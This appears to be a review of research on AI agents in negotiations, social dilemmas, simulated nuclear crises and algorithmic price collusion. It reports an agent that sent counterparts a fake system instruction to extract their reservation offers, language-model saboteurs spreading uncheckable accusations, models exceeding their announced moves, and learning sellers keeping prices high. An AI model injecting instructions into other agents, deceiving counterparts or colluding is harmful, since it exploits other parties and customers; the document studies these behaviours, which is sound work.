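Agents scored far fewer points when they failed to agree. In the job negotiations, 69% ended in a deal and agents averaged 1,634 points overall. Each failure was worth 500 points, so agents must have averaged about 2,140 when they reached a deal. The same calculation gives about 2,720 for the rental contract.

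One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to a press release from MIT Sloan (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to get much value. In this case, the option to leave protected the other agents from a bad deal and limited what the ruthless agent could gain.

The results for all agents are less one-sided. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as assertiveness. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in the contract negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals because the other side could leave. In the price negotiations, they still came out ahead on average.

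Not every exploited agent left, either. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a fake system instruction that tricked them into revealing the offers they would accept. It ranked in the bottom 12% of all agents on its counterparts' ratings of the negotiations, but it was among the best at claiming value.

The competition does not show the effect of allowing exit, because every negotiation allowed it. The people who wrote the instructions also chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, so warm agents may have had better instructions in other ways. Each negotiation was independent of the others, so an agent could not walk away to get better treatment next time. A purely self-interested agent would have accepted any contract worth more than 500 points. Agents that walked away were either refusing offers worth less than that or giving up points.

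The designers, unlike their agents, could learn between rounds. They received feedback after the preliminary round, in which the agents bargained only over the price of a table. The 157 people who entered both rounds then made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

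## What changes when agents can build reputations, punish, delegate or sign contracts?

An agent that walks away from a defector limits its own loss, but the defector can go on to exploit someone else. Agents can do more to discourage defection if they can look up a stranger's past actions, give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, hand their decision to a third party or sign a binding contract. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with reputation, delegation and contracts, but not punishment, in the same four games.

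### Four mechanisms compared

The experiment included five models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) and GPT-4o from 2024. The models played in nearly every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
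- **Reputation.** Players get new partners at random in every round, and see what each new partner did in its last three rounds.
- **Mediation.** A player may let a mediator choose its move. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do.
- **Contract.** Players may sign an agreement that moves points between them depending on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a design. The models then voted for every design they approved of, and played with one of the most popular.

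Without any mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its moves, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated in about a fifth.

The next table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. Players score 0 if all defect and 100 if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn more.

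| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation (partner's moves) | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation (fuller record) | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

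Contracts did best on average and reputation did worst, but the order varied from game to game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and reputation did not help in the traveler's dilemma.

Theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although repetition and reputation need a high enough δ, and reputation also needs the fuller record. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under each mechanism. The differences therefore come from how the models play, including how well they design mediators and contracts. When the models cooperated, they mostly cited self-interest, so the mechanisms did not depend on goodwill.

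Selection had opposite effects with and without a mechanism. Without one, GPT-4o lost points to the defectors and disappeared, which lowered the average further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that failed to cooperate earned less and lost their users. In a public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B went from second-best earner to second-worst because the other models' shares changed. The models did not learn during these simulations, so near-perfect cooperation after selection means that some of the six cooperate almost perfectly with each other, and that users who choose models by the points they earn would end up with those models.

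### Delegating to a mediator

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **You delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns you as much as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 1 point more if the other player delegates. It also earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Delegating is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than another move and sometimes better. Both players can delegate without trusting each other, because a player who delegates alone earns as much as one who defects.

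The protection disappears if the mediator also cooperates when only one player delegates. A player who expects the other to delegate would then get 3 points by defecting but only 2 by delegating. The test therefore includes designing the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's designs often failed.

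A well-designed mediator did not help models that did not delegate to it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which is the main reason mediation did worse than contracts before selection and about equally well afterwards. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant move but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

Two players can also delegate without a shared mediator if each submits a program that can read the other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. If you submit that program, I do best by submitting it too. But two companies are unlikely to write identical code, and any difference leads to defection.

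A more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, such as 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other until one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. Without ε, the simulations would never end. If you cooperate with this program, you lose 1 point but raise its chance of cooperating by 1 − ε. Its cooperation gives you 2 points, so you score more on average by cooperating whenever ε is below 1/2.

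### Signing a contract

Now suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **You defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

You now get 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is strictly dominant. When both defect, the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 point would also make cooperation strictly dominant. Players also have a reason to sign, because they can expect 2 points each with the contract and 1 without it.

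With the mediator, a player who expects the other to defect does equally well by delegating or defecting. Once both players have signed the contract, each does better by cooperating even if it expects the other to defect, so neither has to predict what the other will do. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models needed the simplest reasoning for this final decision.

The models' proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, both familiar games. In the trust game, where the players have different roles, Claude's contracts did so 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

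A contract can also transfer points in a way that leaves one player worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got from universal defection. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from universal cooperation. These averages varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A group's average payoff can therefore look good even when one member loses points to the others.

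### Why cooperation falls when partners change

An agent can retaliate against a partner that defected only if the two meet again. Otherwise, any punishment has to come from other agents, who must know about the defection.

Suppose each new partner learns of your past defections with probability q, and defects if it learns of any. If you always defect, you get 3 points in the first round. After that, you get 1 point from each partner who knows and 3 from each who does not, or 3 − 2q on average. If you always cooperate, you get 2 points every round. Working through the sums as before, cooperation is at least as good when

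q × δ ≥ 1/2.

If everyone knows (q = 1), this is the usual threshold of δ = 1/2. If δ is 0.8, at least 62.5% of new partners must know. Just below that level, a player gains by defecting in every round. The social-network model mentioned earlier has a similarly sharp boundary.

The record must also contain enough information to distinguish exploitation from punishment. Suppose Agent 7 defected in its last round. If its partner had always cooperated, Agent 7 was exploiting it, but if the partner was a known exploiter, Agent 7 was punishing it, which deters others from exploiting. *First-order information* covers only what Agent 7 did, while *higher-order information* also includes who its partner was and how that partner had behaved before.

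With first-order information alone, a player who punishes an exploiter damages her own reputation, so she may do better to cooperate with the exploiter and let others punish. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues avoids this problem with a rule called *standing*. Everyone starts out "good", and a player becomes "bad" only by defecting against someone good. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, so punishing a bad player doesn't damage the punisher's reputation. Applying the rule reliably requires an unlimited record of who met whom. With first-order information, they could prove only a weaker result, in which cooperation is an equilibrium but players might not want to carry out the threat to punish.

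In the experiments, the fuller record led to slightly less cooperation on average than the simpler one, possibly because the models found its nested lists of past partners hard to use. The gap comes largely from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of record length and δ, and across all five, players averaged 1.44 points a round with either kind of record.

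The models showed other signs of handling reputation badly. They cooperated more when the record was shorter or when another round was less likely, although a good reputation should be worth less when future rounds are less likely. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A reputation system needs the opposite, because a player gains nothing from a good record if players without a record are treated better.

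However, the comparison is confounded with timing, because players lack a record only in the first round. By the time a partner has a record, the model itself may have met several defectors, and that partner may have defected two or three rounds earlier. An experimenter would have to introduce newcomers in later rounds to find out whether a cooperative record itself makes a model more suspicious.

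In the first round under reputation, all the models except the two Geminis defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so most players entered the second round with a record of defection. The models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of their explanations, but did not describe their moves as returning a favour or a slight. A 2001 experiment with human players and a somewhat different game suggested that people give more in such indirect arrangements than in direct ones.

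### Who pays for punishment?

In *costly punishment*, an agent gives up some points to take a larger number from a free-rider. This can target the free-rider alone, whereas withholding a contribution punishes the whole group.

In the three-player public goods game, a lone free-rider gets 2 points instead of the 1.5 she would get by contributing. Suppose another player can take 3 points from her for every point spent. That player could spend 0.2 to fine her 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 she gained. If she then contributes, the other two players each earn 0.5 more in the next round. Either of them would come out 0.3 ahead by punishing her, but each would rather the other did it. Economists call this a *second-order* free-rider problem. If the game is about to end or the players are about to separate, the punisher gains nothing.

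One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this in a *diner's dilemma*, where friends split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four, ten times over. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies from a 1992 model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson:

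- *Easy-going cooperators* order the cheap meal and never punish.
- *Cooperator-punishers* order the cheap meal and punish those who don't.
- *Moralists* do the same, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- *Reluctant cooperators* order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, then cooperate without punishing others.

After each meal, an agent compared its score with a randomly chosen agent's score and was more likely to copy that agent's strategy if the other agent had scored higher. The table shows which strategies remained.

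| Damage per point the punisher pays | Two reluctant cooperators at the start | Three at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators | Reluctant cooperators |
| 3 points | Moralists and cooperator-punishers | Moralists |
| 6 points | Moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers |

Explicit, heavy punishment kept the expensive orders from spreading. Moralists could survive because they lowered the payoff of cooperating without punishing. Once everyone left is willing to punish, nobody loses payoff by punishing, so moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same and which of them prevails is random.

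Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the study preliminary. They ran each of the six versions once, with only eight agents. The agents always followed their assigned strategies, so none had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile. The study shows that punishment can work among language models instructed to punish.

When models can choose whether to punish, they seem less inclined to do so than people are. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, the agents could join a group that allowed sanctions. Members could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. In the human experiment the study was based on, people punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded. For the models, released in 2024 and early 2025, the ratio ranged from 0 to 0.88. Llama 3.3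 70B hardly punished, yet contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time.

A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), reports that the option to punish raises people's contributions by about twelve tokens in the final round but slightly lowered those of language-model agents, at every model size tested. The amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the amount it dealt out in the next round, so the agents weren't retaliating.

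Groups of agents also tend not to write costly punishment into their rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six copies of GPT-OSS-120B proposed and voted on rules for three games, including a public goods game. In 30 runs, ten of them in the public goods game, no group proposed that members pay to punish free-riders, though one group's rules did include a 5% penalty for low contributions. An automated search that tried out sets of rules and kept the best arrived at "contribute 10 tokens" and "punish non-contributors". Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines contributions, survival and free-riding, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

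The search found both rules together, so the result doesn't show how much the punishment added. The rules also stayed the same when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that every token in the pool lost a quarter of its value. Contributing no longer helped anyone, but the imposed rules still required it, and they went from the best of the options to the worst. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new payoffs and did better.

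### A market with saboteurs

The ranking of mechanisms looks different in a more complicated setting. Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could defect by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, Ng and Shen added programs that always defected, until these saboteurs made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table gives the average utility of the original agents.

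| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 (no saboteurs) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Reputation scores and a choice of trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends traders | 318 | 1,288 |
| None (messages only) | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | 189 | 685 |

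Mediation again did well, but contracts did worse than no mechanism. One reason is that agents in this market already had something to lose by defecting. They traded with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and could see how each had treated them, so the row labelled "none" is closer to a repeated game than to a single-round one. Contracts also took several steps to arrange. Agents completed fewer than a quarter as many trades with contracts as without, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due despite a 6-point penalty for doing so.

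Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, these agents should have earned about as much as those with no mechanism, and they earned 40% less even before the saboteurs arrived. Perhaps they punished too much, or the extra option distracted them from trading. Ng and Shen don't report how often agents punished, so it's hard to tell.

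The researchers then replaced the simple saboteurs with language models and rewrote the models' instructions six times to make them more harmful. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Total utility fell by 13% even with a mediator, which can guarantee a trade but can't make two agents willing to make one.

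All these figures come from single runs. The first set of hostile instructions raised utility by 14%, which suggests that chance could produce differences as large as the effect of the worst attack. The gap between mediation and costly punishment is probably real, but chance may explain the order in the middle of the table.

### What each mechanism needs from outside the game

In these experiments, the researchers' software supplies whatever a mechanism needs in order to work. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to provide it.

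**Reputation** depends on lasting identities and accurate records. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each agent had a fixed ID number, and the program recorded every move correctly. If an operator could restart an agent under a new name, a defector could escape its record and exploit one partner after another, as long as others cooperated with newcomers. Distrusting all newcomers would guard against this, but it would also penalize the honest ones.

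**Mediation** needs a third party that has the power to act for both sides and that both trust to do what it announced. A mediator that secretly favoured one player could cooperate on behalf of one delegator and defect on behalf of the other, so players would need to inspect its instructions and know that it will follow them. Programs that read each other's code don't need a third party, but each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

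**Contracts** need someone who can see what each party did and enforce payment. The parties also need something to pay with, and Tewolde and colleagues note that people often cannot transfer what they value, for example when one of them is attached to an object that means little to the other. Real contracts also leave things out. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between self-interested play and the best joint result.

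**Costly punishment** works only if agents can identify and reach the defector, and one of them is willing to give up some of its own payoff to punish it. A group can share that loss by contributing to a central authority that punishes defectors, but its members then have to decide who contributes, which is another public goods game.

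## Do agents choose conciliatory moves in simulated crises that offer them?

In the games described so far, agents had only a few moves. Governments in a military crisis have many, from withdrawing troops to launching missiles, and they usually have no mediator or enforceable contract to rely on. Some researchers have therefore built simulations with many options, so that an agent can back down a little, a lot or not at all.

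An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of the same language model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

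Later studies used newer models, let different models face each other, and varied deadlines, wording and the country a model advises.

### A menu with eight concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against its own copy, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, the two sides simultaneously chose one move each from a list of 30. Payne gave every move a value, but the models saw only the move's description.

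| Kind of move | Number of moves | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear threats, demonstrations and limited strikes | 9 | 125 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1000 |

In about 650 choices, no model made a concession. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced their use of force. They returned to pre-crisis positions 45 times, and at least 268 of their moves were nuclear threats or worse.

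The next table shows the percentage of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | 125 or above | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Payne describes level 450 as the start of actual nuclear use. But levels 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a model could pass 450 without firing a weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the program randomly replaced a lower move with a higher one.

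In the prisoner's dilemma, most models cooperate with their own copies. In the simulated crisis, two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and little territory changed hands.

### What deadlines changed

In nine games, the models were told only that play would last at most 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The table leaves out a model's wins against a copy of itself.

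| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average move without a deadline | Average move with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. In the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no more turns to recover. This resembles the last round of a prisoner's dilemma when the players know it is the last. GPT-4 had not changed its play in that round.

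However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which raised the stakes. The models read in one prompt that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation, and in another that defeat would destroy their nation and that they must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. That would suggest that the deadline mattered, but his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario. Running each story with and without a deadline would settle the question.

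### Broken promises and accidents

Each turn, a model also announced what it intended to do. The other side saw the announcement only afterwards, alongside the actual move. The two sides therefore couldn't use announcements to agree to de-escalate in the same turn, but they could build or lose trust over time.

Each model's prompt listed the opponent's announcements and moves from the last five turns. If an opponent had made a nuclear move far beyond what it had announced, the prompt mentioned this for longer, with a "memory" percentage that fell by about 15% a turn. Payne designed this to imitate how people remember betrayals.

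Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its moves below level 200. It went further than announced in 70% of its moves between 200 and 500, and in 60% of those above 500. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, and its opponents learned to discount its threats. Gemini twice predicted a milder move just before GPT-5.2 made its most extreme moves.

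GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint did not protect it in the games without deadlines, where holding back while losing never improved its position. Threats rarely made opponents back down either. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. All of Payne's games included the record of broken promises, so we don't know how much that record contributed to the escalation.

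The simulation also contained accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt suggested that the model might explain them, but no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Unlike two tit-for-tat players stuck retaliating against each other, these models could have explained themselves, though their opponents might not have believed them.

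### High-stakes stories with only two moves

Some of the same models do choose conciliatory moves in a much simpler test, *GT-HarmBench*. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios (an earlier version had 2,009). In one, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Every scenario is a single round between two players with two possible moves each, and follows the structure of one of six games.

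Each of fifteen models played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the two copies reached an outcome with the highest combined payoff, and how often they would have done so by choosing at random.

| Game | The difficulty | Models | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting | 47% | 25% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but it's worst for both if neither does | 77% | 25% or more |
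| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky alone | 57% | 25% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 50% |
| Coordination | Both need to pick the same option | 80% | 50% |
| No conflict | None | 100% | 25% |

The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios. They did about as well as chance in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, results ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

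GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash made no concessions in Payne's crises, but each reached the best joint outcome, which requires at least one side to give way, in 91% of the Chicken scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate was 59% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Gemini. The payoffs probably explain much of this difference, because giving way in Chicken is the best reply to an opponent who won't. However, the scenarios for the two games also had different storylines.

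The models' choices depended on how the game was presented, even when the game itself stayed the same. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the rate of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time.

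The researchers also tested five mechanisms on six models by adding a description of each to the prompt. A mediator that privately recommended a move to each player raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points from a baseline of 62%. This mediator only gave advice, whereas the one in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments played on the agents' behalf. Some of the gain may therefore come from models following a suggestion in their prompt.

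Contracts raised the rate by only 3 points, and in Chicken they did harm. Models often refused to give way when told that the other side would. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% when models exchanged messages. In Chicken, a believable promise to give way makes it safe for the other side to press on, much as GPT-5.2's restraint made it safe for its opponents to escalate.

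### Why a peaceful option might go unused

There are at least three possible reasons why the models in Payne's simulation never made a concession.

**Concessions may have been losing moves.** The side that chose the higher-valued move generally took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their moves, and a 5-point lead won the game. The balance stayed the same if both sides backed down equally or escalated equally. Restraint spared both sides' forces and lowered the risk of mutual destruction, but unlike the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, the score that decided the winner did not reward mutual cooperation. Surrender also meant defeat, unlike the exit options discussed earlier.

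This easily explains why no model surrendered, but it's less clear why none made a symbolic gesture. That move had a value of −5, so a model that chose it should have lost only slightly more territory than by returning to pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times.

**The prompt may have cast the models as rivals.** Payne assigned one side the role of aggressor in every game. He described one leader as needing to project strength and the other as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. In one scenario, he told the model that its allies would defect if it backed down. The models used these cues. For example, Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing its role as aggressor and the warning in the prompt that the opportunity might not come again.

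Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, and that their styles persisted when they switched sides. So the roles did not dictate every move. But every game included a role of this kind, so comparing the models can't show whether they would have made concessions without one.

**The models may not have considered conceding.** With 30 options, a model might focus on a few and ignore the rest. Claude did consider backing down at least once, writing that this would show every rival that pressure works. Payne does not report how often the models' 780,000 words of reasoning mention a concession, but other researchers could count this because he published his full results. He suggests that training may have made it harder for models to capitulate than to escalate.

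Three changes to the simulation could help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Change to test it | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions lose | Reward both sides when both withdraw, and keep the roles | Models start to concede |
| The role discourages them | Describe the leaders and stakes neutrally, and keep the scoring | Models concede more often |
| Models overlook them | Ask for an assessment of every option before the choice | Models concede more often with the same scoring and roles |

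Researchers would also need to change the model's role and the payoffs together, because a model might recognise that conceding loses the game and refuse to do it in any role. If models still ignored concessions when conceding won the game, the payoffs could not be the reason.

A search of research papers in October 2026 found no rerun of Payne's simulation with different payoffs or roles, so the closest evidence comes from other set-ups.

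Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for one-off advice in 76 crisis scenarios. The five options included "no escalation", and there was no territory to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58% of its responses. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its responses and to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%. So models select a peaceful option in some settings, but this test differs from Payne's in too many ways to show which difference matters.

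In the same study, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and had no significant effect on the other five.

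Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the language of the prompt. One side could win outright by launching a nuclear weapon. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, so the payoffs alone did not determine the choice.

Chance also affects these choices. When Jensen and colleagues gave models each crisis prompt five times, the models chose the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. Payne's 21 games are too few to reliably separate a model's habits from chance, though chance is unlikely to explain why none of the roughly 650 choices was a concession.

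The models might also have chosen a different kind of concession if it had been available. In a follow-up test on arms control, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options. Models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. All the concessions on Payne's menu were one-sided. A model could have publicly offered to withdraw its troops if the other side did the same, but it had no move to carry out such an exchange.

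## When is cooperation between AI agents itself the harm?

In a simulated nuclear crisis, almost everyone would be better off if the two sides cooperated. But when two competing sellers both keep their prices high, they reach the cooperative outcome of their own game, and their customers pay more. Cooperation that benefits the agents and harms somebody else is called *collusion*.

Some of the cooperation in earlier sections would count as collusion in a real market. When two sellers in the traveler's dilemma both name $5, the customer pays $5 instead of the $2 they would have paid at the end of a price war. The contracts that helped models cooperate in this game would be price fixing between real sellers. The "memory curse" might benefit customers, since models with long records named the highest price less often.

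The payoff table of a social dilemma lists only the players' points. A cartel and a fair partnership can therefore have identical tables, and the same reciprocity can sustain both.

### How learning sellers kept prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. Two Q-learners sold competing products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, each learner chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

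The demand formula in the study gives these results when both sellers charge the same price:

| Price | Profit per seller | Potential customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 94% |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 73% |

The competitive price is the equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price gives the sellers the highest joint profit. If one seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the other can earn 0.412 for one round by charging about 1.66. With the monopoly profit as R, the competitive profit as P and 0.412 as T, the grim-trigger threshold for the discount factor δ is about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues used a δ of 0.95, so the sellers had good reason to keep prices high if each expected the other to punish a cut.

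The researchers ran 1,000 games at each setting and let each continue until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). Two sellers reached 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. At the setting the researchers studied most closely, two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

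To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut typically cost the seller that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. The sellers never adopted grim trigger, probably because one of them would sooner or later have experimented with a lower price and trapped both in a long punishment.

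When Calvano and colleagues removed the learners' memory, profits were only slightly higher than the list of 15 prices would produce by itself, since two sellers choosing the nearest listed price above the competitive one would score about 12%. Learners with memory scored only 16% when the discount factor was 0.35. They concluded that the high prices depended on punishment, which requires both memory and some weight on the future.

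Memoryless learners do not always compete, however. In a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, sellers without memory restricted output even more than sellers with it. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the memoryless sellers had failed to learn the best strategy. In later work, cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" if it occurs because the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut.

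### Was it really punishment?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners and then froze their strategies. It found the same high prices and the same price war after a forced cut. But when one seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other lowered its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.

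This result alone does not rule out a punishment strategy, which could respond to any departure from the usual prices. But in 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible states. These pairs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, so a return to high prices after an undercut is weak evidence of punishment.

They also calculated the best possible reply to each frozen strategy. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a seller that planned further ahead could have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until they met the original study's stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the learners had stopped experimenting and never found the profitable deviations. They did not test learners without memory,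 so their account does not explain why memory made such a difference in the original experiment.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, since customers pay the same price however it arises. It notes that others reserve the term for prices that several firms jointly sustain. How the prices arise matters more to a regulator choosing a remedy, because competition law typically targets explicit agreements and the learning algorithms in this paper made none.

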